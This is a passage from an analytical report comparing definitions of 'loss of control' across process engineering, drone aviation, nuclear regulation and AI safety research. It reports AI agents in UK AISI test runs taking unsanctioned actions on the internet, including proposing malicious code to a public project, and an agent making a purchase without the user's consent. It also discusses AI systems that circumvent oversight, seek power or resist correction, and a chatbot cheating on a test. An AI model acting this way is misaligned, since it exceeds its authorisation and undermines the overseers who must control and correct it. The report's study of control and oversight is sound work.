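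Aviation has separate terms for a lost link and a flyaway. The FAA's definition of a lost link, which Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces, includes the case in which the pilot cannot control the aircraft and it will therefore perform a "predictable or planned maneuver". The definition in a National Academies glossary omits the manoeuvre and requires only that the remote pilot can no longer manage the flight. A flyaway is a drone flying off without following any plan.

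The FAA treats a lost link differently from a flyaway. Under its *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021), a lost link that triggers a programmed response belongs on a form for minor unexpected events. A flyaway caused by a failure of the flight control system must be reported immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Air traffic controllers make a similar distinction. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, they switch to a separate chapter of their procedures when a drone departs from its programmed lost-link route.

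The pilot is equally powerless in both cases, but a drone on its lost-link route is doing something people approved in advance, and other people can predict where it will go. In aviation practice, prior approval and predictability therefore count as an acceptable substitute for intervention during minor outages.

They are not a full substitute, though. Suppose a helicopter comes low along the power line 20 seconds into the return. If the link were working, the pilot would order the drone down at once, but without it the drone stays at 60 metres, because the stored plan reflects only what the pilot knew before take-off. People want to be able to intervene mainly so that they can respond to things they did not know beforehand.

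A designer could add a second radio, or a device separate from the autopilot that detects other aircraft and orders a descent. That device would be an external agent in ISO/IEC's sense. The drone would then still be under control with respect to helicopters, but not with respect to children at the landing spot whom only the pilot could see. It seems better to assess control separately for each hazard than once for the whole flight.

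### Unauthorised actions that have an effect

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, define loss of control by what a system did, without asking who could have stopped it. Their subject is AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. Let s be the state of the agent's environment at some moment and a the action it takes. People have lost control of the agent if three things are true at any moment in the task:

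- a is not in A(s), the set of actions that the operator has authorised in state s.
- a changes something that an outside observer could detect.
- No prevention mechanism interrupts the change.

An agent does not meet the definition if it only considers a forbidden action, announces that it will take one, or tries to take one and is blocked.

The lost-link drone passes this test for all 70 seconds, because the pilot authorised the return. The test gives stranger results for the tank. Suppose the operators let a learned controller move the steam valve but not change the set point. If it raises the set point from 60 to 61 °C, that counts as a loss of control, even though the change is harmless and an operator can undo it in seconds. If the thermometer sticks at 50 °C and the controller boils the tank by holding the valve 90% open, that does not count as a loss of control, because the controller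 was allowed to open the valve that far. The operators could fix this by authorising valve movements only while the true temperature is below 90 °C, but the authorisation would then contain the safe limits, and the test would rely mostly on the process view.

The effect-based definition is easier to audit than one based on the ability to intervene, because auditors can apply it to a log of what happened and don't have to establish what somebody could have done. But it gives no warning, since a controller that issues forbidden commands every day counts as fully controlled as long as something blocks them.

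### The UK test runs of July 2026

The two tests give different answers in a real case. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), between 25 and 28 July agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The most serious attempts failed. Some actions had a limited effect in the real world, but the investigation has found no resulting harm.

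Under the effect-based definition this was a loss of control, at least for the actions that had an effect, if one accepts AISI's judgement of what was out of bounds. AISI made that judgement afterwards. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid what they went on to do, so nobody had written down the set A(s) beforehand.

Whether anyone could intervene in time also depends on how finely one divides the actions. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. The maintainer blocked the code from being inserted, but if posting the proposal counts as the action, it succeeded, and anyone could see the result.

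For the intervention test, the time that counts starts with the agents' action, and up to three days passed between that action and the alert. The case looks more favourable at first because staff plainly could stop the agents, and the Eurasia Review piece describes it as unauthorised activity followed by containment. In ISO/IEC's terms, the second condition held throughout, since the runs ended when staff ended them. The first condition was weaker because there was no monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code before the alert, terminating the runs would have come too late.

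So AISI could always stop the runs, but until the alert it had no dependable way to limit their effects on outsiders. The person who stopped the worst attempt was doing routine review for somebody else's project. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases, and it is adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It also warns against generalising from these runs, because staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters and, in some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

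### When stopping is dangerous or comes too late

Stopping is a poor way to intervene in many machines. An airliner whose computers and engines all stop at cruising altitude is in more danger than before. The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat by radioactive decay after the chain reaction ends, so a shutdown command that also stopped the cooling pumps could wreck the reactor.

Defenders of the view reply that stopping is only one form of intervention. ISO/IEC refers to "feasible" instructions, and "stop" is not a feasible instruction for an aircraft in the air. The FAA's guidance describes a pilot who overrides the person at the controls by putting the drone into a pre-programmed "safe" mode, such as a hover, a holding pattern or a return home. On this reading, people need some command that puts the system in a safe state, whether or not that state is "off".

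This reply is right, but it makes the requirement harder to meet. One working valve is enough to shut off steam, but diverting an aircraft takes a pilot or an autopilot that can still fly it. If there is no pilot and the only autopilot is malfunctioning, nothing can carry out the command to divert. For machines like aircraft, the ability to intervene depends on a second, independent controller that can take over the regulation.

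In almost every kind of plant, some events happen too fast for people to step in. If only a person's action counted as intervention, a tank that could overheat in two minutes would be out of control all day, however good its trip was. The Eurasia Review piece proposes that where events outrun people, people should set the limits in advance, and mechanisms that the AI cannot rewrite or bypass should enforce them. When the evidence that a system is within its authority is missing, its permissions should shrink and it should move to a safer mode that people have already tested. ISO/IEC's definition already allows this, because the trip can be the external agent.

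However, ISO/IEC's definition allows the external agent to be a second learned system, which someone must also be able to stop. This chain of safeguards has to end in something simple enough to test thoroughly, such as a relief valve or a hard-wired trip. Even simple devices can work against each other, as the generators' self-protection did in the Iberian blackout, where being able to stop each machine in time was not enough to control the grid.

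It is also unclear what "can intervene" means for a person. Suppose the operator falls asleep beside a working stop switch and the tank boils. If "can" means only that the switch works, the tank was under control throughout, which is absurd. If it includes noticing and deciding, as the sum of times above does, then control depends on how alert the operator is at that moment, which a test of the switch can't measure. The Eurasia Review piece recommends testing the whole response under stress and not relying on the average. An operator who usually closes the hand valve in 12 minutes but takes 40 on one night in twenty averages 13.4 minutes, but still loses control of the tank on the slow night.

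## The view that operating without human understanding and assent is loss of control

A working stop switch doesn't help an operator who sees no reason to press it. Some people therefore hold that a system is under control only while somebody understands what it is doing and has agreed to it. Suppose a learned controller keeps the heated tank at 60 °C for a year, and nobody at the company knows how it decides or ever approved the way it works. By this definition nobody controlled the tank that year, although the temperature never left its limits and the stop switch worked every day.

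Few people state this view so bluntly. The arguments for it come from cybernetics, cockpit design, nuclear regulation and the ethics of weapons, and they do not all support the same requirement.

### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may understand a machine too late to correct it. He allowed that people can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did it, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener was responding to the common belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, and so must always stay open to correction.

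Wiener thought that people who can stop a machine may not know when to stop it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. He thought automatic programming made the problem worse, because it left both designer and operator without a real understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions.

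Wiener's main example was a checkers program that analyzed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control", even though the makers could presumably still have switched them off.

He also imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Every machine could have been within its safe limits, and the owner could have stopped the line on any day, but he didn't know that he needed to.

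The bottle factory is a good argument against a narrow version of the intervention view, in which a working switch is enough for control. It is weaker against the version that counts the time people need to notice a problem, because going six months without noticing fails that test too. Wiener mostly argues that people need understanding to intervene in time, which gives less support to the claim that a lack of understanding is itself a loss of control.

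Wiener wrote that if nobody can interrupt a machine, people had better be "quite sure" beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was asking for human understanding and assent in advance.

### Informed, involved and in command

Charles Billings of NASA turned similar concerns into principles for cockpits. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) starts from the premise that pilots are responsible for the flight and must therefore be in command. To command effectively they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. The automation therefore has to behave predictably and let pilots monitor it. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996) bases the later version of the principles on experience with highly automated aircraft, including many incidents and a few serious accidents.

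Being informed is close to what this report calls understanding, and being in command includes assent. Being involved is a further requirement, since a pilot could have nothing to do for six hours despite having read every message on the display and approved the autopilot's mode.

The principles are harder to apply to a chemical plant, where a few operators may supervise hundreds of feedback loops and cannot be involved in each one. At most, a designer can involve them in setting targets and choosing between ways of running the plant, while the controllers adjust the individual valves.

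### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began to use the phrase *meaningful human control* in the debate over autonomous weapons. It describes how people might control a machine that they are not operating from moment to moment. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes as his starting point:

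- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and intentions.
- **Tracing.** At least one person can exert control over the system, understands it, and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

Suppose a worker is repairing a pipe beside the heated tank, and the operators would want the liquid cooler until she finishes. A controller whose only inputs are the temperature and the price of steam cannot respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition in this respect, however well it holds the liquid at 60 °C.

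Tracing can fail even when every fact is known to somebody. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the training data included no inflow colder than 5 °C, and the operator knows that the factory draws river water in winter, but neither knows what the other knows. Together they know enough to see the danger, but neither of them sees it, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

Calvert reviews several attempts to make these conditions usable. In work on weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed that people confine the system to an approved "box", keep every critical event under human control, or monitor the system constantly and step in when necessary. On the tank, these policies could mean a permitted range for the valve, an operator's approval for any set point above 65 °C, and a person watching the display. They later proposed if-then rules that match the human action to the task, the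 place and how the system works. A factory's rule could be "if the product is new, an engineer approves each set point".

In research on automated driving, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged human reasons on a scale from *proximal*, such as a driver's reason for braking now, to *distal*, such as a society's traffic norms. Calvert and colleagues then produced a score for tracing by estimating how far each person connected with the vehicle can exert meaningful control. The score makes it possible to compare two designs, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. The conditions are easier to meet in robotic surgery for now, because the robot usually copies the surgeon's hand movements.

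Work on meaningful human control is less advanced in industrial plants than in defence, driving and healthcare, which is why Calvert left energy and manufacturing out of his review. He says the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems.

A Norwegian project called MIDAS is trying to bring meaningful human control into maritime work. The research institute SINTEF Digital contributes expertise in human factors, and the classification society DNV in ship safety. In Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the researcher Gunhild Sætren says that operators need real authority, situational awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. An emergency override or a final approval button gives only the appearance of control to someone who lacks the information to use it. The project's methods include task analysis,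 workload assessment, alarm design and realistic operational testing.

An engineer can carry out a workload assessment, but not an instruction to "respond to human reasons". But Sætren's list has no figures, and two of its four items, time and the ability to intervene, already belong to the intervention view. The other two, authority and awareness, are roughly the same as assent and understanding.

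### "Knowledge and consent" in US nuclear rules

One regulator has written a very similar view into law. Section 50.54(j) of the US nuclear regulations covers equipment that can affect a reactor's power but is not one of its controls. The regulations define controls as the mechanisms that directly affect the power level or the reactivity, which is roughly the chain reaction's tendency to grow or die away. A steam valve is a plausible example of the other equipment, because in most pressurised-water reactors, drawing more steam cools the water that returns to the core, which raises the power.

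Under U.S. nuclear regulations, equipment other than the controls that may affect a reactor's reactivity or power level may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. A technician who opened such a valve without telling the operator would break the rule even if the reactor stayed within every limit and the operator could have shut it down at once. The rule therefore forbids what the understanding-and-assent view objects to, though it doesn't call it a loss of control. A plant manager without an operator's licence cannot give the required consent.

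The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires less in its newer rules. Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The equivalent paragraph in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires a licensed operator to monitor plant conditions while somebody operates the equipment, but does not mention consent.

Part 53 relaxes even the monitoring requirement for *load following*, in which signals from outside the plant, for example from the grid, automatically change its output. The older section 50.54 does not permit load following. Part 53 permits it if an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with stricter trip settings than usual can immediately reject a demand that would threaten safe operation. When an automated system fills this role, the plant can change its power without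 anyone consenting to the particular change.

The NRC's Part 57 proposal for microreactors, which may produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, goes further. It would let applicants include design features and operating programmes for off-site or autonomous operation, according to an NRC summary. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

The NRC's requirements for operators would depend on whether a plant needs them to limit radiation in an accident. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) classes a plant as operator-independent if it can stay within a dose limit without any action by an operator. NRC slides give the limit as 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in the unrestricted area around the reactor, over a broad range of accidents. Operators of such a plant would hold a general licence,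 which covers them as a group and needs no individual application. The company would train and examine them, and they would not have to pass a medical examination.

Even at these plants, only licensed people could operate the controls, and one of them would have to monitor the plant whenever someone operated other equipment that could affect its power. The NRC would also approve the staffing plan and the examination programme before the reactor ran. So autonomous operation under Part 57 would still involve a good deal of human assent, but people would give most of it when they licensed the plant rather than in the control room.

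These rules are still changing. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC wanted comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects, by 15 June 2026. The executive order behind the proposal requires a final rule by 23 November 2026. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different measure as the first major reactor rule change completed under that order, so the microreactor rule, Part 57, was still a proposal then. The consent rule may not last, since Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing more generally.

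### Understanding what, and agreeing to what?

"Understanding" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and different people usually have them.

| What the person understands | Example on the heated tank | Who is most likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how the controller turns readings into commands | The formula for the valve, or the network's structure and training | Designer |
| Present state: what is happening now | The liquid is at 62 °C and the valve is closing | Operator |
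| Purpose: what the controller is trying to achieve | It holds 60 °C, or it saves steam as long as the liquid stays above 55 °C | Owner or process engineer |
| Limits: where its competence ends | It has never handled an inflow colder than 5 °C | Designer or tester |

An engineer can work out a simple controller's limits from its formula. The tank's formula was 40 + 5 × (60 − T), so the valve is fully open at 48 °C and fully closed at 68 °C. Outside that range, the controller can't adjust the valve any further. But an engineer can print out every number in a neural network and still have no idea how it will respond to river water in January.

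Operators need to know an automated system's present state, limits and purpose, but it seems a mistake to insist that they understand its mechanism. Airline pilots do not read the autopilot's code, and reading it would not help them much in an emergency. Purpose matters because an operator who thinks the controller is holding 60 °C will mistake an intended drift down to 55 °C for a fault.

Assent varies in a similar way:

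- **To each action.** The operator approves every new set point before the controller uses it.
- **To a mode.** The operator switches on a steam-saving mode and accepts whatever it does until switching it off again.
- **To a range of actions.** Engineers allow the controller to choose any valve opening between 20% and 60%.
- **To the deployment.** The company decides to install the controller, and a regulator may have to agree.

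Approving each action is out of the question for a fast loop. A controller that adjusts the valve once a second makes 86,400 adjustments a day. A program that proposes one set point an hour makes 24 proposals, which a person could at least read. (Whether people think about requests that they approve all day is a matter for experiment.)

A broader approval requires the person giving it to predict more. An operator approving one set point mainly needs to know the current state of the tank, while a company approving a deployment needs to know how the controller will behave next winter, with other operators and perhaps another product. The people who give the broadest approvals are often managers who know the least about the controller's limits, even though these approvals require the most knowledge of them.

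It also matters whose assent counts. The operator, designer, owner, regulator and people living near the plant may all disagree. An owner might want to run a reactor closer to its limits to save fuel, while neighbours who would bear part of the risk object. The NRC's process lets the neighbours comment on a rule and perhaps get a hearing on a particular plant, but it gives them no veto. If control required the consent of everyone exposed to the risk, very few plants would ever have been under control. A workable definition therefore has to specify who is authorised to assent, and its adequacy depends on how well those people represent everyone else.

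### Automatic trips and approval in advance

Taken literally, the definition makes every automatic trip a loss of control, including the tank's trip at 80 °C, even though a trip that waited for approval would be less safe. US reactors also shut down automatically, and the NRC has never treated that as a breach of its consent rule.

The usual answer is that people agreed to the trip when they approved the design. This is convincing for a trip because of some particular facts about trips:

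1. The people who approved it knew what it does and what sets it off.
2. It still follows the rule that they approved.
3. It acts in the kind of situation they had in mind.
4. They can withdraw their approval and run the plant some other way, if only by shutting it down.

A learned controller can fall short on any of these, starting with the first. Suppose a network controls the steam valve using six readings, each of which can take 100 values. There are a trillion possible combinations, so a reviewer who checked the network's response to one combination per second would need about 32,000 years to check them all.

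Engineers would approve a range of valve openings, such as 20% to 60%, rather than each movement individually, and block anything outside it. This covers each movement, but not every pattern of movements. For example, a controller that swung the valve between 20% and 60% every few seconds would stay within the range but wear the valve out. Engineers could prevent this by also limiting the valve's speed, but only if they had thought of the problem.

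### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that keeps learning after it is approved complicates the second condition. Suppose a company approves a network in January, and it adjusts itself every night. By June it may respond differently to the same readings, although its name and paperwork have not changed. The checkers programs Wiener discussed were an early case. Their makers had approved the learning method but could not have approved the resulting play, because they had not foreseen it.

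The company could freeze the network, which would make the approval valid again but lose the benefit of further learning. It could test and approve every new version, but with nightly updates the engineers would have to sign 365 approvals a year, and they would probably soon do so without much thought. Or it could approve the learning procedure together with outer limits that the network cannot change, such as the valve range and an independent trip.

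Outer limits look like the most practical choice, and they may be enough to keep a simple tank safe. But engineers would then understand only what the controller cannot do, not what it will do. If the controller learned to save steam by running at 56 °C, and this slowly spoiled the product, it would still be within every limit, and the owner would be in the same position as Wiener's bottle manufacturer.

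Calvert is more optimistic about learning, and writes that one can assume an automated vehicle that uses AI is learning to perform better and to follow human reasons more closely. That seems too generous as a general assumption, because a controller gets better at whatever its training rewards. If it is rewarded for lowering the steam bill, a year of learning could take it further from what the operators want.

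### Situations nobody foresaw

People can only approve responses to events they have anticipated. The Iberian scheme for disconnecting customers, for example, was approved only for a different kind of emergency from the one that occurred.

The NRC acknowledges in its microreactor proposal that it "cannot predict every possible scenario". It would therefore let senior or generally licensed operators authorise a departure from the licence conditions when an emergency requires it. Part 53 already has such a provision, which also requires a qualified person to approve the action beforehand. The regulator therefore still requires a person to assent to the particular action when advance approval doesn't cover the situation.

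This is a sensible precaution, but the NRC does not expect the operators of an operator-independent plant to have any part in safety functions, and it notes that at some plants they may go very long periods without working the reactivity controls by hand. One of them may still have to decide whether to break the plant's own rules during an event that no designer imagined. Their assent would matter most in such an event, and they would have the least experience to base it on.

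The company could instead approve a default in advance, such as shutting off the steam whenever the readings are unlike any in the training data. People could then consent to the response without having to imagine the event, and this works well for a tank that is safe once the heat is off. But the system has to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, and it may fail to do so if a thermometer sticks at 60 °C, because that reading looks normal.

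### Passive loss of control

AI researchers have written most directly about the fourth condition, that people can still withdraw their approval. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. In *active* loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight and intervention are impractical or impossible.

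A factory could lose control in this way over several years. In the first year, a learned system proposes set points and an engineer approves each one. The proposals are good, so in the second year the company lets the system apply them directly. In the third year, the company connects more tanks, and the system begins making trade-offs between them that no engineer can follow. In the fifth year, the last person who knows how to run the plant without the system retires. Managers approved every step, and the software never resisted anyone. But if the managers wanted to withdraw their approval, they would have no other way to run the plant, and a shutdown might cost more than the company could afford.

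An auditor who checked only for assent would find nothing wrong with this factory, because all the signatures are there. But the people signing no longer understand what they are approving, and in practice they no longer have a choice. People also hand a decision to a machine when they install a trip, but they keep both understanding and choice, because any engineer can still explain the trip and operators can still shut off the steam without it.

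Passive loss is narrower than the bare definition. If the factory's engineers could not explain the system's choices but could go back to the old formula tomorrow, they would not have lost control passively, because oversight would still be possible. They would have lost control under the broader view that running a system without understanding it is itself a loss of control. The narrower position is easier to defend because it concerns something the company can no longer do.

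Uuk and colleagues also describe Roman Yampolskiy's category of *delegated control*, in which a system acts on its prediction of what people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that handing all decisions to such a system would amount to losing control. Delegated control differs from a trip, where people agreed to the rule in advance, because the system only predicts that they would agree. If the prediction is wrong, nobody has assented at all. A plant that relied on such predictions would meet the assent requirement only if people had separately approved the range of decisions the system could make this way.

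The evidence on how often passive loss happens is thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI systems from up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. They studied systems that might seek power and resist correction and left out the passive and delegated routes, so their verdict does not apply to the factory above.

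A company could gather some of its own evidence by running the plant without the learned system for one shift a month, with the independent protection still in place. If the operators can run the plant this way, they can still withdraw their approval of the system. If after two years they no longer can, the company will find out while the learned system is still working and there is time to retrain them.

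## The view that the term should be kept for failures that are hard to reverse

People who hold the fourth view use "loss of control" only for failures that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only with great difficulty. They use words such as "malfunction" or "deviation" for the rest. If a company finds its operators out of practice while it can still retrain them, it has had a useful warning, but people who hold this view would not call it a loss of control.

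Their best argument is that people need the term to identify emergencies that may call for a drastic response. Suppose a chemical plant has 500 feedback loops, and each drifts out of its normal range about twice a week. If every drift is a loss of control, the plant has 1,000 a week, and the manager can't tell from a report of one more whether to evacuate the site. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, because the response to a real emergency can itself do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a plan for containing AI systems that goes as far as shutting down power infrastructure and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Supporters of the narrow definition argue that a term used to trigger such a plan shouldn't also cover a chatbot cheating on a test.

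### The International AI Safety Report's definition

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts. In its loss of control scenarios, at least one general-purpose AI system is outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses.

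A case can count as loss of control under one wording but not the other. Suppose a general-purpose model runs a region's power stations and ignores its operators. The operators know they could stop it by cutting the power to its data centre, but this would also black out the region for a week. Because there is a clear but extremely costly way to regain control, the case fits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 one. Now suppose that nobody knows how to stop the model for two days, until a technician finds that unplugging one cable does it. The 2025 wording fits those two days, but the 2026 wording arguably never applies, because regaining control was not costly.

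The report's glossary defines "control" much more broadly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. An operator whose console freezes for an hour has lost control in that sense, without being in a "loss of control scenario". The report treats most present-day misbehaviour as a problem of reliability, in a separate section, and a footnote sets passive loss of control aside. (The Singapore document includes it.)

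Like the European code, the definition covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes other systems even if they cause permanent damage. It also gives no figure for "extremely costly".

Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, but distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the first, people need a plan for containing the system and removing the threat. In the second, a response plan is no use, so people have to act beforehand. For example, physical shutdown switches under human control could make recovery possible, though still costly.

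This definition is awkward because how reversible a failure is depends on the surroundings as well as on the controller. If the same network made the same mistake at two plants, only the one without a hand valve on the steam pipe would be in serious trouble. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response to accidental loss of control also includes automated kill switches. An incident that a kill switch ends at once doesn't look extremely costly to reverse, so the scheme seems to cover some events that its own definition excludes.

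### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues do put a figure on the boundary. They sort events by *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence has two parts: stopping the AI system from taking further harmful actions, and stopping the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up. The result is three degrees:

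- **Deviation.** The event causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control.** The event causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containing it is possible.
- **Strict loss of control.** The harm is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

They use "loss of control" only for the last two.

To find out where the boundaries should lie, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, chosen mainly because they discuss where AI progress might lead. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so they counted a scenario if it could reasonably fit any of four published definitions. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate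 its economic cost. They took half of the estimates from existing studies of similar events and roughly calculated the other half themselves.

The 12 scenarios include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a large war and four human extinctions. Their costs run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so Stix and colleagues put them on a logarithmic scale:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

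A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded band, and the four extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control.

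They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, reasoning that events cost more when they hurt more people or last longer, as long blackouts do. They accept that cost may not be the perfect measure, but consider severity and persistence close to equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Every point on the chart therefore lies on the diagonal, so the chart cannot show a disaster that is over in seconds or a harmless fault that nobody can fix for a month.

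Stix and colleagues infer from the chart that "loss of control" does not cover events below the $1.4 billion line, or any AI incident that had happened when they wrote. The evidence for putting the line there is weak. The least costly scenario was more than 20 times above it, so a line at $10 billion would have fitted the 12 scenarios equally well. Works about the future of AI were also unlikely to describe a boiled-over tank in enough detail to estimate its cost. The survey is reasonable evidence of what AI researchers worry about, but it is little help to an engineer deciding where to draw the line at a plant.

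They also acknowledge that waiting for large events is a problem, because control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. In one of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and the agent bought it without the user's consent. Very little money was at stake, but an agent that skips a required approval when shopping might also skip one when changing a set point, so a plant manager would want to hear about it even if it isn't called loss of control.

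### A fatal accident that ranks as a deviation

Suppose a runaway reaction at a chemical plant kills three workers and costs $200 million in repairs, lost production and compensation. The accident scores 56 on the scale, six points below the line, so it counts as a deviation, like the unwanted purchase. Under the EU's Seveso directive, the same event would be a major accident.

Adding a value for the lives lost makes little difference. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the total rises to $230 million. The total would reach $1.4 billion only if the accident killed 120 people.

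The choice of threshold matters more. The 2011 assessment had several, and Stix and colleagues took the highest of those based on economic loss. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million in direct losses, and these events seem closer to an explosion at a plant than a data breach does. If they had used that threshold, the accident could have met it and counted as a bounded loss of control, even with the same three deaths and financial losses.

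The natural reply is that Stix and colleagues made the scale for national preparedness. A national government can't treat every $200 million accident as a threat to the country, and it has other ways of dealing with industrial deaths. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the taxonomy as approximate and meant to give policymakers a vocabulary. It warns that confusing the degrees could lead to overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones. Stix and colleagues also call deviations undesirable and think limiting them is important.

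This is a good defence of the scale, but it does not justify using the phrase the same way inside a plant. A company that did so could report ten years without a loss of control even if accidents at its reactors killed someone every year.

The argument about alarms is also weaker against the process view than it first appears. The 1,000 weekly drifts were departures from the normal range, while Barrett and colleagues say control is lost when a system is outside its safety constraints. A well-run plant should seldom violate those constraints, so a manager could take every violation seriously without getting too many reports to handle.

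### Loss of control of a drone operation

Drone regulators use a definition that also depends on recovery, but on a much smaller scale. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, is a method for judging whether a drone operation is safe enough to approve. In the current edition, 2.5, an operation is either in control or in a state of "loss of control of the operation".

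The drone normally stays inside a planned space, the *flight geography*. This is surrounded by a *contingency volume*, and a drone that enters it is always in an abnormal situation. The crew must then carry out contingency procedures to bring it back. Examples in the previous edition, reproduced by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, are returning home, taking manual control and landing at a pre-determined site. That edition pairs loss of control with an emergency, or "unrecovered state", in which the crew lands as soon as possible or triggers a system that ends the flight. In the UK version, found in a glossary on Dronedesk's website, crews are to apply contingency procedures in an abnormal situation "to prevent a loss of control". Loss of control therefore begins when contingency procedures can no longer handle the situation.

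When the drone inspecting a power line lost its radio link, its pilot lost control for 70 seconds on the intervention view, unless somebody or something else could step in. Under SORA, returning home is a contingency procedure, so the operation is abnormal but still in control as long as the return is working. If the battery is too weak for the trip and the drone must land immediately in whatever field is below, the operation is out of control, even if the drone lands undamaged.

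SORA also assumes that loss of control will happen at a certain rate. Riskier operations need a higher one of its six assurance levels, and higher levels have lower acceptable rates. EASA (2025), the EU's aviation regulator, describes the levels in almost the same words. According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Transpordiamet, the Estonian transport agency, the assumed probability per flight hour is 10^−n for level n. A level II operation should therefore lose control less than once in a hundred flight hours, and a level VI operation less than once in a million.

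The safety target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours. A level II operation that lost control once every hundred hours would lose it 10,000 times in a million hours. To meet the target, fewer than one in 10,000 of these events could be fatal, assuming each fatal event kills one person. JARUS therefore expects nearly all of them to be harmless to bystanders, and almost none would count as loss of control on Apollo's scale.

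SORA's test is easier to apply during an emergency than a test based on total cost, because nobody knows the total cost yet and a failure that looks permanent may turn out to be easy to fix. While the drone is still in the air, a crew can ask whether any contingency procedure will still work. But the answer depends on having good procedures. An operator who wrote none would count as having lost control as soon as a gust pushed the drone off its route.

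### Measuring persistence at a plant

A plant could use Stix and colleagues' idea of persistence by measuring it in the time and means needed to regain a safe state instead of in dollars. Both parts of the idea, disconnecting the controller and stopping the process, apply directly. At the heated tank, operators might disconnect a faulty controller in ten seconds, which would also shut off the steam. In a reactor that makes its own heat, disconnecting the controller does not stop the reaction, and stopping it takes nearly all the recovery time.

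The table shows three invented events. Apollo's scale makes all of them deviations, but they need very different responses.

| Event | Harm and cost | Time and means to regain a safe state |
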